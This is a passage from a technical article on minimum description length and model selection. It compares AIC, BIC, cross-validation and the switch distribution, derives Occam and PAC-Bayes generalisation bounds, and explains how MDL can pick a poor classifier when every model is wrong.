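AIC has the advantage when no candidate contains the truth but larger and larger models approach it, as polynomials approach a curve that is not a polynomial. The best model for prediction then grows with the sample, and a heavy penalty delays the switch to larger models. According to Grünwald and Roos, predictions based on AIC tend to converge to the best ones faster than those based on BIC, by a factor of order log n. This advantage requires a fairly short list of models. When the number of candidates grows exponentially with the sample, as it can when the candidates are all subsets of many variables, AIC overfits severely.

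### Why no method fully achieves both aims

Yuhong Yang proved in 2005 that in some linear regression problems no method can be consistent and also have the best possible worst-case rate of prediction error. The theorem covers methods that average over models as well as those that select one.

The Gaussian measurements show how the conflict arises. If the true mean is zero, a consistent method must select the zero-mean model with probability approaching one as n grows. Now suppose the true mean is c/√n for some fixed number c. Samples of size n are then so similar to samples with mean zero that the method must still select the zero-mean model with probability approaching one. Its squared error is therefore about c²/n, whereas always estimating the mean would give 1/n. Since c can be arbitrarily large, no fixed multiple of 1/n bounds the worst-case error.

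With 1,000 measurements, for example, BIC selects the larger model only if the sample average is more than 2.6 standard errors from zero. If the true mean is two standard errors from zero, BIC selects the smaller model about 73% of the time, and the squared error is then 4/n, compared with an expected 1/n from estimating the mean. For any fixed mean other than zero, BIC eventually selects the right model, but the theorem concerns the worst mean at each sample size, which moves closer to zero as n grows.

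### Why mixture codes change models too late

Part of MDL's disadvantage in prediction is avoidable. Van Erven and colleagues attribute this part to what they call the catch-up phenomenon, which they illustrate with the text of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. They predicted each character with two mixture codes, one for first-order Markov chains and one for second-order chains. The book uses 84 symbols, so the first-order model has 6,972 parameters and the second-order model has 585,648.

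The second-order code has far more parameters to estimate, and after 26,000 characters it was about 7,200 bits behind. From then on it made better predictions, but its total code length didn't fall below the first-order code's until about character 58,000. MDL compares totals, so it kept selecting the first-order model for 32,000 characters after that model began predicting worse. Averaging over the two models doesn't help much, because nearly all the weight goes to the model with the shorter total. In the 2008 version of *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, the same comparison on *The Picture of Dorian Gray* gave a longer delay, from about character 100,000 to 310,000.

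The phenomenon can also occur with a smaller difference in size. For the Gaussian measurements with a mean of 0.1, estimating the mean predicts better after 100 measurements. But its total description length includes the early losses from estimating with little data, so the total becomes shorter only after roughly 650 measurements.

### A code that changes models part-way

Van Erven and colleagues proposed a remedy, the switch distribution, in *Catching Up Faster in Bayesian Model Selection and Model Averaging* (2007). An ordinary mixture over models puts a prior on which model to use for the whole sequence, whereas the switch distribution puts a prior on schedules, such as "use model 1 for the first 26,000 characters and model 2 after that". It averages the probabilities that the schedules assign to the data, weighted by that prior.

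One suitable prior gives probability 2^(−m) to schedules with m segments and probability 1/(t(t − 1)) to a first change at item t. It treats the models as equally likely in each segment. For a single change near character 26,000, the number of segments adds 2 bits, the time of the change adds 29.3 bits, and the choice of model adds 1 bit for each of the two segments. The switch code is therefore at most about 33 bits longer than the code of someone who knew the best time to change, and the change saves about 7,200 bits. If changing never helps, the switch code is at most one bit longer than the ordinary mixture.

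There are too many schedules to list, but an algorithm can add up their contributions one item at a time. For a fixed list of models, the algorithm's running time is proportional to the number of items times the number of models. To select a model, we choose the one with the greatest total weight for predicting the next item.

Selection by the switch distribution is consistent under conditions only slightly stronger than those for ordinary mixture codes, again with exceptions that have zero prior weight. For standard problems with independent observations and a truth outside every candidate model, Van Erven and colleagues also prove that the worst-case total excess prediction loss of one version of the switch distribution grows no faster than that of any selection method, including AIC. The theorem applies only if the number of models grows no faster than some power of n, so it doesn't cover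 all subsets of a long list of variables.

These results do not contradict Yang's theorem, which concerns the error at a single sample size rather than the total over all sample sizes up to n. Van der Pas and Grünwald's *Almost the Best of Three Worlds* applies Yang's stricter standard to the switch distribution. It shows that when the switch distribution chooses between two nested exponential families, its worst-case error is within a factor of order log log n of the best possible rate. With natural logarithms, log log n is only about 2.6 for a million observations.

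Van Erven and colleagues tested the methods on simulated curve fitting with Gaussian noise. In the first experiment, the true curve was a third-degree polynomial, and the candidates had degrees from 0 to 6. BIC and the ordinary mixture needed more data than the other methods to detect the third degree. AIC detected it soonest but often chose a higher degree, even late in the 1,000 observations. AIC still had the smallest total loss at the end, followed by the faster versions of the switch distribution, with BIC and the ordinary mixture last. The total excess loss was only about 20 bits.

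In the second experiment, the true curve was a step function, which no polynomial matches exactly, and the candidates went up to degree 35. From about 300 observations on, AIC and the switch distribution chose similar degrees, while BIC and the ordinary mixture were much slower to move to higher degrees. The differences in total loss were also much larger than in the first experiment.

### A test on noisy labels

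The choice of code can cause larger errors than a late change of model. Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997), in *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*, compared three methods on a problem with a known answer. The inputs were random points between 0 and 1. The true function divided this range into 100 equal segments and labelled them 0 and 1 in alternation. Noise then reversed some of the labels, with a probability of 0.2 in one setting. For each number of switches d, an algorithm found the function that made the fewest mistakes on the m training examples, and each method then had to choose d:

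- Two-part MDL minimised the bits needed to state which of the m positions are switches and which of the m labels are mistakes.
- Guaranteed risk minimisation, a method by the statistician Vladimir Vapnik, starts from an upper bound on the generalisation gap. Kearns and colleagues minimised e + (d/m)(1 + √(1 + em/d)), where e is the training error. They had dropped a logarithmic factor that made the original rule uncompetitive.
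- Cross-validation held back some of the examples and chose the function with the fewest mistakes on them.

Kearns and colleagues found that no method was best throughout, that the rankings varied even on simple problems, and that multiplying the penalties by a constant could not remove this variation.

The table compares the two penalties on three functions. The values are approximate and are for 1,000 examples with 20% noise.

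| Function | Switches | Training mistakes | Two-part length (bits) | Guaranteed-risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 500 | 995 | 0.50 |
| True function | 99 | 200 | 1,178 | 0.47 |
| Reproduces every label | 355 | 0 | 933 | 0.71 |

The function that reproduces every label, noise included, gives the shortest two-part description, although it gives the wrong label on just over a fifth of the range. Even the best-fitting function with 99 switches, which makes roughly 140 training mistakes, takes about 1,040 bits. The code compresses the labels because neighbouring labels agree more often than not, but it doesn't separate the pattern from the noise. With 4,000 examples, the true function instead gives the shorter description, by about 100 bits.

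Kearns and colleagues also proved that the problem extends beyond one code. Any rule that scores each candidate using only its training error, its complexity and the sample size will have a large generalisation error on at least one of two types of learning problem, while cross-validation does well on both. Two learning problems can have similar training errors but need different levels of complexity, and held-back examples can reveal the difference. Cross-validation fits the function to fewer examples, but this does much harm only if the missing examples would have brought a sudden improvement.

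Viswanathan, Wallace and colleagues (1999) replied in *Finding Outpoints in Noisy Binary Sequences* that the MDL code in this test was inefficient and that a better code changes the outcome. The inefficiency is plausible because the code specifies the exact example at which each switch occurs, although with 20% noise the data often leave that position uncertain by an example or more. As with the grid for the coin's θ, unnecessary precision lengthens the description of the hypothesis.

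The reply weakens the experiment as evidence against MDL in general, but it concedes that the principle alone did not prevent a poor choice of code. A user with real data would not know the true function, so could not compare the codes by their errors against it. A better code does not refute the theorem, which still applies if the code's length depends only on training error, complexity and sample size. The theorem might not apply to a code that uses other features of the data. It does not apply to prequential codes, for example, because they score predictions of examples not yet used in fitting.

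### Comparing theories of choice

*Theory as data compression*, published in August 2026, applies MDL to economic theories that are hard to compare by counting parameters. In one simulation, people state the sure amount of money they value as much as each of 50 lotteries. Expected utility theory explains their answers by the diminishing value of extra money, and the dual theory by distorted probabilities. Both theories have two parameters in this simulation, but Rissanen's formula gives expected utility a complexity of 2.7 bits and the dual theory 7.4 bits.

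When expected utility generated the answers, AIC and BIC identified it in only 48% of the simulations, cross-validation in 68% and MDL in 99%. When the dual theory generated them, every method identified it at least 99% of the time. *Theory as data compression* attributes cross-validation's errors to unstable estimates. The 50 answers determine the parameters of expected utility so poorly that the false theory often predicts the held-back answers better. When cross-validation chose the false theory, it had therefore often chosen the better predictor.

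The methods also selected different models when applied to data from real people. The table shows which model each method selected for 179 participants in an earlier experiment, who each valued 50 lotteries.

| Method | One parameter, for probabilities | Two parameters, for probabilities | Four parameters, for probabilities and money | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDL | 86 | 56 | 15 | 22 |
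| BIC | 49 | 70 | 44 | 16 |
| AIC | 29 | 53 | 76 | 21 |
| Cross-validation | 26 | 43 | 78 | 32 |

Nobody knows which model, if any, generated these answers, so MDL's selection of simpler models is not evidence that it was right. The complexities also come from a large-sample formula applied to 50 observations per person, and they would be infinite without a lower limit on the noise. Cross-validation gives more direct evidence about predicting a participant's next answer, and it selected the four-parameter model for 78 people, compared with 15 for MDL.

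## When does a short description guarantee small error on new data?

Description length, unlike a cross-validation score, is not computed by testing a fitted hypothesis on held-back data, so we need a theorem to relate it to error on new data. Several theorems do this, but they use different quantities. The table lists four quantities called description length or complexity, with their values for ten tosses and eight heads.

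| Quantity | Value (bits) | What the theorems limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis alone (eleven-value grid) | 3.46 | Gap between training error and true error |
| Hypothesis plus data (two-part code) | 10.68 | Distance from the selected distribution to the true one |
| Data in a one-part code (NML) | 9.44 | Average loss of a series of forecasts |
| COMP | 2.22 | Error of estimators that search a whole model |

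A short total description does not imply a short hypothesis. In the noisy-label test by Kearns and colleagues, the shortest message used all of its 933 bits to describe a function that reproduced every label. The message for the true function took 1,178 bits, of which 461 described the function and 717 marked the labels that noise had reversed. *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (2025) adjusts the balance between the two parts by multiplying the length of the hypothesis by a weight λ, which equals 1 in the ordinary two-part code.

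### The Occam bound

The simplest guarantee uses only the length of the hypothesis, |h|. Suppose that m training examples and all future examples come independently from the same distribution, and that each hypothesis h predicts a label for every input. Its training error is the fraction of the m labels it gets wrong, and its true error is the probability that it gets a new label wrong. For any prefix code chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

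true error ≤ training error + √((|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

The proof starts with a single hypothesis chosen before the data arrive. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its training error falls more than ε below its true error is at most e^(−2mε²). But a learner picks h after seeing the data, and may pick one whose training error is misleadingly low, so we need bounds that hold for all hypotheses simultaneously.

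The proof allows the bound to fail for each hypothesis h with probability at most δ · 2^(−|h|), so longer hypotheses get a smaller allowance. Setting e^(−2mε²) equal to this allowance and solving for ε gives the square root in the bound. The probability that the bound fails for at least one hypothesis is at most the sum of the allowances, which is δ times the sum of 2^(−|h|). The sum of 2^(−|h|) is at most one by the Kraft inequality, so the total probability of failure is at most δ.

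If the hypothesis makes no training errors, a better bound is available. A hypothesis with true error ε labels all m examples correctly with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−mε). The same division of δ then gives

true error ≤ (|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

The table applies both bounds to 50,000 examples with δ = 0.05.

| Length of hypothesis (bits) | Largest gap | Largest true error if training error is zero |
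|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.027 | 0.0014 |
| 1,000 | 0.083 | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 1,000,000 | no limit | no limit |

In the last row both formulas give values above one, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed one. The general bound reaches one at a description length of about 144,000 bits, or just under three bits per example.

As with any code, the learner has to fix this one before seeing the labels. If the learner could afterwards assign the codeword 1 to a lookup table of the observed labels, the formula would give an upper bound on the gap below 0.007, even if the table was wrong on half of all new examples. The learner may choose among 1,024 codes if all of them were fixed in advance, but naming the chosen one takes ten more bits.

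The bound also does not imply that a hypothesis with a long description has large error. The true error of a hypothesis does not depend on the code, so an accurate hypothesis stays accurate even if it is given a million-bit codeword, though the bound no longer guarantees its accuracy. The proof does not require hypotheses with short codewords to be simple in any other sense.

Langford (2005) proves that the Occam bound cannot be improved without extra information. Suppose 1,024 hypotheses with ten-bit codewords all guess at random, independently. Each has a true error of 0.5, but on 100 examples the luckiest will typically get about 66 right. Its training error is then 0.34, which is 0.16 below its true error, and the bound allows a gap of 0.22. In practice, hypotheses often make similar mistakes, which leaves fewer chances for a lucky fit, but a bound that depends only on codeword lengths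 cannot account for this.

### Distance from the true distribution

The Occam bound applies to error rates. For two-part codes whose hypotheses are probability distributions, Barron and Cover (1991), in *Minimum complexity density estimation*, proved a guarantee about the distribution that the code selects. Let p be the distribution that generates each of n independent observations, and let q be a distribution on the coded list. D(p‖q) is the expected number of extra bits per observation from using the code for q instead of the code for p. The index of resolvability is

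min over q of [D(p‖q) + L(q)/n].

The index measures the best available compromise between an accurate description of p and a short one. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the code uses 1 bit to name the fair coin and 4.46 bits to name any value from the eleven-value grid. Using the fair coin's code adds 0.029 bits per toss. The index is the smallest sum, over the candidates, of these extra bits per toss and the naming bits divided by the number of tosses. After 50 tosses, the sum is 0.049 bits for the fair coin and 0.089 for θ = 0.6. From about 120 tosses on, θ = 0.6 has the smaller sum, and after 1,000 tosses the index is 0.0045 bits.

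Barron and Cover showed that the index limits the extra bits per observation in the two-part message, and that it also limits how far the selected distribution tends to be from p. The second result requires charging more than the true code length for the hypothesis. Barron, Huang and colleagues (2008), in *MDL, Penalized Likelihood, and Statistical Risk*, give a short proof for a rule that minimises −log2 q(x) + 2L(q), where x is the whole data set. It has four steps:

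1. For each q on the list, let A(q) be the expected value of √(q(x)/p(x)). It equals one if q is p and is smaller otherwise, so −2 log2 A(q) can serve as a distance between the two.
2. Dividing √(q(x)/p(x)) by A(q) gives a ratio with an expected value of one. Multiply each ratio by 2^(−L(q)) and add them all up. By the Kraft inequality, the expected value of this sum S is at most one.
3. The term for the selected distribution, q̂, cannot be larger than S. Taking logarithms and doubling gives −2 log2 A(q̂) ≤ log2(p(x)/q̂(x)) + 2L(q̂) + 2 log2 S.
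4. The expected value of log2 S is at most zero. The rest of the right-hand side is what the rule minimises, apart from a term that is the same for every q. Its expected value is therefore no larger than nD(p‖q) + 2L(q) for any q on the list.

Dividing by n shows that the expected distance per observation is at most the index of resolvability with L(q) doubled. The doubling comes from the square root, which halves the logarithm of q(x)/p(x) but not the code length. If an exponent η between zero and one replaces the square root, 2L(q) becomes L(q)/η, which approaches L(q) as η approaches one. But the guarantee also gets weaker, because for distributions close to p the bound on the distance grows like 1/(1 − η). At η = 1 the proof gives no bound, because the expected value of q(x)/p(x) is normally one for every q, so A(q) no longer depends on the distance between q and p.

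Barron and colleagues also show that the outcome is unlikely to be much worse than the average. The chance that the distance per observation, in natural logarithms, exceeds the excess length per observation by more than τ is at most e^(−nτ/2). With 1,000 observations and τ = 0.01, the chance is at most 0.7%.

The list of distributions has to be countable. *Finite-sample risk bounds for maximum likelihood estimation with arbitrary penalties* (2017) mentions this as a limitation, because statisticians usually want to search over continuous parameters. The 2008 proof extends to continuous parameters if each value has a stand-in on a coded list and the penalty covers twice the stand-in's code length plus the effect of the substitution. The penalty in the lasso, a popular method for regression with many variables, is a multiple of the sum of the absolute coefficients. It meets this condition if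 the multiple is large enough, although it was not designed as a code length.

MDL's predictions can converge even when observations are not independent, although independence affects the rate. Hutter's *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* proves that if a countable list of candidate distributions contains the true one, MDL's predictions converge to those of the true distribution, however the observations depend on each other. The result is asymptotic, so it gives no error bound for a particular sample size.

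### Complexity of a whole model

An estimator such as maximum likelihood searches a continuous model without assigning a codeword to each hypothesis, so a version of COMP replaces the code length. Grünwald and Mehta (2017), in *A Tight Excess Risk Bound via a Unified PAC-Bayesian–Rademacher–Shtarkov–MDL Complexity*, replace every distribution q in the model with a blend of q and the true distribution p, proportional to p^(1−η) q^η. They then compute the normalising sum as for NML, adding up the probability of each possible data set under the blend for its best-fitting q. The logarithm of this sum is COMP_η. At η = 1 the blend is q itself, so COMP_η equals ordinary COMP. For ten tosses of a fair coin, COMP_η is 2.22 bits at η = 1 and 1.97 bits at η = ½.

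Grünwald and Roos state that when the model contains p, the estimator converges to p if COMP_η grows more slowly than n for some exponent η below one. Slower growth means faster convergence. This condition is weaker than Barron and Cover's, and it applies to luckiness functions and to models too large to describe with a fixed number of parameters.

At η = 1, slow growth no longer guarantees convergence. Grünwald and Roos call this ironic, because η = 1 is the case that fits MDL best. The condition is too weak there because every two-part code satisfies it, including any that converge to the wrong distribution. With the code's own probabilities as the luckiness function, the normalising sum is at most one for any list of distributions, so its logarithm never exceeds zero.

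When the exponent is below one, COMP_η depends on the unknown p, so a statistician cannot compute it the way one computes COMP. Grünwald and Mehta instead bound it using quantities from learning theory, in particular Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of predictors can fit random labels. Ordinary COMP is similar, since it reflects how many data sets a model can fit well.

The same method works for other measures of error. Grünwald and Mehta turn each predictor into a distribution whose log loss rises in proportion to the predictor's loss, such as its squared error. Their main theorem uses the training losses and COMP_η to bound how much a predictor's expected loss can exceed that of the best predictor in the set. How quickly the bound shrinks depends on how easy the problem is, which a user may not know.

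### From total loss to individual forecasts

A one-part code length is a sum of prediction losses, so its connection with new data is more direct. If the observations are independent and come from one source, the forecast made after t − 1 observations has the same expected loss on observation t as on any other new observation. The code length divided by n is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average loss of the n successive forecasts on new data, even if the model is wrong. For the ten tosses, the half-a-head rule gives 9.26/10 = 0.93 bits per toss.

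When the model contains the true distribution, we can say more. For a good universal code, the expected total exceeds that of the true distribution by about (k/2) ln n, in natural logarithms, plus a constant. This excess is the sum of the expected excess losses of the individual forecasts. The total up to step t exceeds the total up to step t − 1 by

(k/2)(ln t − ln(t − 1)) ≈ k/(2t).

For a coin, the excess loss at toss 1,000 should thus be about 0.0005, or 0.0007 bits.

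The argument assumes that the total grows smoothly. A forecaster could predict as well as the true distribution except at tosses 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and lose an extra half bit at each of those. The total excess after n tosses would be ½ log2 n bits, the same as for a good universal code. But the forecaster would still lose half a bit at toss 1,048,576, where smooth growth would make the loss less than a millionth of a bit. A small total means that large losses are infrequent, but one could still occur at the step that matters.

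Grünwald and Roos describe the expected error at a single step as an open question for universal codes in general. It can be calculated directly in simple cases. For the half-a-head rule, the expected excess loss at step t is about 1/(2t). More generally, one can keep all n forecasting distributions and predict with their average. The expected excess loss of this average forecast is at most the total excess divided by n, because the log loss of an average forecast is never more than the average of the log losses. For 1,000 tosses this bound is about 0.005 bits, seven times the value from the 1/(2t) formula.

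### Sending labels to someone who has the inputs

The Occam bound requires a code for hypotheses that doesn't depend on the training data. In *PAC-MDL Bounds*, Blum and Langford (2003) let the code depend on the examples' inputs but not their labels. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which describes guarantees that hold with high probability and up to a small error. They split m + n examples at random into m for training and n for testing. A sender and a receiver both have all the inputs, and the sender transmits a string from which the receiver works out a label for every example.

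The labels produced by any one string of |σ| bits contain some number of mistakes, which the random split divides between the training and test sets. If few land in the training set, many are unlikely to land in the test set. The bound is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no string makes more test mistakes than the largest number whose chance is at least δ · 2^(−|σ|). As in the Occam bound, the Kraft inequality keeps the total chance of failure below δ.

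The bound is simple when the two sets are the same size and there are no training mistakes. The chance that all b mistakes land in the test set is at most 2^(−b), so b can be at most |σ| + log2(1/δ). Each bit in the description therefore allows roughly one test mistake. With 50,000 examples in each set and δ = 0.05, a 1,000-bit string guarantees at most 1,004 mistakes, an error rate of 2%.

Because the receiver has the inputs, the string can refer to them. Some learning algorithms, such as support vector machines, produce a classifier that depends on only a few of the training examples. If 100 examples are enough, the sender can identify them among the 100,000 and give their labels, and the receiver can run the algorithm on them. This takes about 1,240 bits, however many parameters the classifier has. If the classifier makes no training mistakes, this length limits its test error to about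 2.5%. Blum and Langford show that several standard bounds in learning theory correspond to different ways of sending the labels.

PAC-Bayes bounds are among them. They apply to a predictor that draws a hypothesis at random from a distribution Q each time it makes a prediction. The learner may choose Q after seeing the data but has to fix a prior distribution P beforehand. In a common version, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

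average true error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m),

where KL(Q‖P) is the expected value of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) when h comes from Q. If Q puts all its weight on one hypothesis and P(h) is 2^(−|h|), then KL(Q‖P) is |h| ln 2, and the result is the Occam bound with a slightly larger second term.

Spreading Q over many hypotheses lowers KL(Q‖P). Suppose 2^200 hypotheses with 1,000-bit codewords all fit the data well. Drawing from them with equal probability reduces KL(Q‖P) from 1,000 ln 2 to 800 ln 2, because the learner need not specify which one to use. For 50,000 examples, the bound on the gap falls from 0.083 to 0.075. Mixture codes save bits over two-part codes in the same way. Langford notes that PAC-Bayes bounds have given practical results for neural networks, whose exact parameters would take far too many bits to state.

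*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) derives a PAC-MDL bound in which prequential regret replaces the length of a trained network's parameters. But the paper's distribution over parameters depends on which examples are in the training set, so the description must also state how the examples were split into training and test sets. For two sets of 50,000 this takes 99,991 bits, and a description of that length could identify the test set and mislabel all of it. The bound therefore allows up to 50,000 test mistakes, whatever the regret. For other sample sizes, the same calculation always allows every test example to be mislabelled, so the theorem as stated guarantees nothing. The paper also reports a close correlation between measured regret and the generalisation gap, and this evidence does not depend on the theorem.

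### Outside the training domain

Most of these guarantees assume that new observations come from the same distribution as the training data. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, study what happens to the shortest fitting rule when the distribution changes. In one example, the task is to recognise strings made of a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s. The training data contain every string of up to four symbols, so the only positive examples are 01 and 0011. A rule that lists these two strings and accepts nothing else may be shorter than one that compares the lengths of the blocks. If it is, MDL selects the list, which rejects 000111 and every longer string of the same kind. This is consistent with the Occam bound, because the list makes no mistakes on strings of up to four symbols.

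Their main theorem compares two kinds of language model. A chain-of-thought model writes all its intermediate steps into one growing text and can read all of it. A recursive model opens a separate text for each subproblem and passes only the answer back. If the correct next step depends only on the current subproblem, both kinds can represent the right rule. A chain-of-thought model can imitate a recursive one with a description at most a constant factor longer, plus a constant. If both have zero training error, the guarantee on new data from the training distribution is therefore nearly as good for either.

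Outside that distribution, reading everything can be a disadvantage. Suppose the chain-of-thought learner finds a rule that fits the training data and is shorter than every fitting rule that reads only the current subproblem. By the theorem, this rule must fail on at least one subproblem from the training data when that subproblem appears without the surrounding text. If the rule answered every such subproblem correctly, it would itself be a fitting rule that needs only the subproblem, so it could not be shorter than all such rules.

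The theorem does not show that a shorter rule of this kind exists in a given case. None can exist if the training data also include each subproblem on its own. A rule that reads only the subproblem stays correct whenever a subproblem from training appears in a new context, but Yang and colleagues give no guarantee for new subproblems.

They also trained small recursive and chain-of-thought models to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions with answers from 0 to 9. On worked solutions of up to 595 tokens, the limit in training, both were right at least 99.6% of the time. On solutions 1.5 to 2 times as long as that limit, the recursive model was right 99.6% of the time and the chain-of-thought model 14.2%. Beyond five times the limit, the figures were 76.4% and 9.7%, and guessing would get about 10%. The recursive model's accuracy fell where some of the subproblems were themselves longer than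 any in training. These results are consistent with the theorem, but they do not show that the chain-of-thought model failed because its rule was shorter, since the training method adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors and does not search for the shortest rule.

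## What happens when every model is wrong or the labels are noisy?

Barron and Cover's theorem guarantees little if every distribution on the coded list is far from the true one, because the index of resolvability then stays large however much data we collect. MDL often still picks the best distribution on the list, but in some problems it picks a much worse one at every sample size.

### Why the truth is hard to beat

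When the true distribution is on the list, a simple inequality protects it. Suppose that p generates the data x, and that q is another distribution, chosen in advance. The expected value of q(x)/p(x) is

Σ p(x) · q(x)/p(x) = Σ q(x) ≤ 1.

A positive quantity with an average of at most one reaches 2^K with probability at most 2^(−K). The code for q is therefore shorter than the code for p by K bits or more with probability at most 2^(−K). This extends the counting argument for coin tosses to any source. By the Kraft inequality, the same limit holds for the probability that at least one code on a list of alternatives is shorter by K bits or more, counting the codeword that identifies it.

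Suppose p is missing from the list and r is the best distribution on it. The expected value of q(x)/r(x) is then Σ p(x) · q(x)/r(x). Because the r in the denominator does not cancel p, this sum can exceed one and can grow exponentially with the number of observations. The code length under q can then be many bits shorter than under r far more often than the inequality would allow if r were true.

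### A bad classifier that keeps winning

Grünwald and Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, constructed a classification problem in which this happens. Each input is an endless string of bits, and classifier j predicts that the label equals bit j. In one version of the problem, each example arises as follows:

1. A fair coin decides whether the label is 0 or 1.
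2. Bit 0 equals the label with probability 0.9.
3. A second coin makes the example hard with probability 0.4 and easy otherwise.
4. On an easy example, all the other bits equal the label. On a hard example, each of them is a separate toss of a fair coin.

Classifier 0 has a true error of 0.1, and every other classifier has 0.2. The two-part code specifies a classifier and then encodes which of the m labels that classifier gets wrong. Suppose specifying classifier 0 takes about 3 bits and specifying classifier j takes about log2 j + 2 log2 log2 j bits, which is close to Rissanen's code for whole numbers.

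Among 10,000 examples, about 4,000 are hard. Each bad classifier has a 2^(−4000) probability of guessing all the hard ones correctly. But the list of bad classifiers is infinite, so one somewhere around number 2^4000 makes no training mistakes.

| Classifier | Name (bits) | Mistakes (bits) | Total (bits) | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 0 | 3 | 4,684 | 4,687 | 0.10 |
| First bad one with no training mistakes | about 4,025 | 0 | about 4,025 | 0.20 |

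MDL selects a bad classifier that fits the sample by luck. More data do not help, because at any sample size the code length is about 0.47 bits per example with the good classifier and about 0.40 with the lucky one. New examples soon show that any particular lucky classifier is bad, but by then another one further down the list fits the larger sample.

The inequality fails here. If labels really differed from bit 0 at random 10% of the time, a given rival would have a probability of at most 2^(−4690) of saving 4,690 bits. The actual probability is about 2^(−4000), and there are enough codewords of around 4,000 bits that one of them belongs to a rival that saves this much.

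Let μ be the error of the best classifier and H(μ) = −μ log2 μ − (1 − μ) log2(1 − μ) the entropy of a coin with bias μ. Grünwald and Langford prove that MDL can select a classifier with any error between μ and H(μ)/2. The gap is largest at μ = 0.2, where the selected classifier can have an error of almost 0.36.

Averaging over the classifiers, as a full Bayesian would, does not remove the problem. Grünwald and Langford change the example so that the bad classifiers occasionally all make the same mistake, which no vote among them can correct. If the best error is 0.2, the Bayesian error can then stay close to 0.26. In their 2004 paper of the same title, they gave the Bayesian method the same limit as MDL. Their 2007 proof establishes only the smaller limit, though they suspect that the larger one is also correct.

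They also found an upper limit on the Bayesian method's error. Whenever the method predicts the wrong label, it has given the right one a probability of at most one half, so encoding that label takes at least one bit. The whole sequence takes only about mH(μ) bits, so the average error cannot be much more than H(μ). H(μ) is 0.08 for μ = 0.01, but 0.72 for μ = 0.2, which is too high to be a useful limit.

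### What has to go wrong

The two-part code treats a mistake as equally likely on every example, and that assumption alone is enough to cause the failure. Suppose bit 0 always equals the label on easy examples and differs from it on a quarter of the hard ones. Classifier 0 still has an error of 0.1, and now no classifier of any kind could do better. The code lengths in the table stay the same, so MDL still selects the bad classifier.

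A code with a separate error rate for hard examples would handle this case correctly. Hard examples are easy to recognise because their first few dozen bits are not all the same. Marking 1,000 mistakes among 4,000 hard examples takes about 3,245 bits, well below the 4,025 needed to name the lucky classifier. According to Grünwald and Langford, some MDL methods for decision trees largely avoid the problem by estimating a separate error rate for each leaf. But such a flexible model may need much more data, and with real data nobody knows in advance how the noise varies.

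We could also enlarge the list by adding every mixture of the distributions already on it. Theorems about mixtures suggest that the method would then converge to the distribution with the lowest log loss, but that distribution may be a poor classifier. In Grünwald and Langford's example there are three classifiers. On each input, one classifier chosen at random is right, and the other two make the same random guess. Each classifier is therefore wrong a third of the time. An equal mixture of the three has a lower log loss than any one of them, 0.79 bits per label against 0.92, but its prediction follows the majority, which is wrong half the time.

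The failure also depends on how slowly the codewords get longer. If naming classifier j took 2 log2 j bits, the same argument would work only for bad classifiers with an error below H(μ)/4, which is 0.117 when μ is 0.1. This is awkward because slowly growing codewords are the standard recommendation in MDL for a list with no natural order. The choice of codeword lengths hardly matters in large samples when the true distribution is on the list, but here it matters at every sample size.

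The list must also be very large. If it is finite, or infinite but of limited flexibility, even the luckiest bad classifier eventually stops fitting the data well by chance. But a list of n classifiers can mislead MDL as long as the sample size m is smaller than log2 n, so a long enough list can do so at any sample size someone is likely to have.

Some people who heard the result objected that the problem was unnatural. Grünwald and Langford agree that nobody is likely to meet it in practice, but argue that related problems could arise in more realistic settings.

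### Charging more for the hypothesis

The rule that minimises the Occam bound selects the good classifier in the example above. With δ = 0.05, the bound on the true error is about 0.12 for classifier 0 and 0.37 for the lucky one. Grünwald and Langford prove that a version of this rule converges to the best error on the list for every source. It gives a bit of the hypothesis more weight than a bit of the data, whereas MDL weights them equally.

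*Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* works out what happens at every price. The rule it studies selects the classifier h that minimises

λ|h| + mH(training error),

where the second term is approximately the number of bits needed to mark the mistakes. Ordinary MDL has λ = 1. Let L* be the true error of some good predictor with a short description. For λ between 0 and 1, the worst error that the rule can have in the limit of unlimited data is

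1 − 2^(−H(L*)/λ).

As in the derivation of the Occam bound, a classifier with true error q gets all m examples right with probability (1 − q)^m. With high probability, then, any classifier that gets them all right has a description of at least −m log2(1 − q) bits, apart from small terms. The rule selected this classifier over the good predictor, so λ|h| is at most about mH(L*). Combining the two bounds gives −λ log2(1 − q) ≤ H(L*), and solving for q gives the formula. When λ is at most 1, a selected classifier that makes some training mistakes cannot have a higher true error than this.

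To show that the limit can be reached, the paper uses a simpler version of Grünwald and Langford's problem, without the distinction between easy and hard examples. Each bad bit equals the label with probability 1 − q, independently of the others. Identifying a bad bit that matches every training label then takes about −m log2(1 − q) bits, which matches the upper bound. For λ above 1, the worst classifier makes some training mistakes and the formula is more complicated. The table gives the limiting error in each case.

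| λ | L* = 0.01 | L* = 0.10 | L* = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.106 | 0.478 | 0.632 |
| 1 (ordinary MDL) | 0.054 | 0.278 | 0.394 |
| 2 | 0.028 | 0.166 | 0.269 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.110 | 0.212 |

With ordinary MDL, the error is below one half whenever L* is. Researchers call this tempered overfitting, because the excess error is lasting but bounded. The error can still be much larger than L*. When L* is 0.01, it can be more than five times as large, and the ratio can grow without limit as L* approaches zero. With λ = 0.5, the result can be worse than guessing once L* exceeds 0.11.

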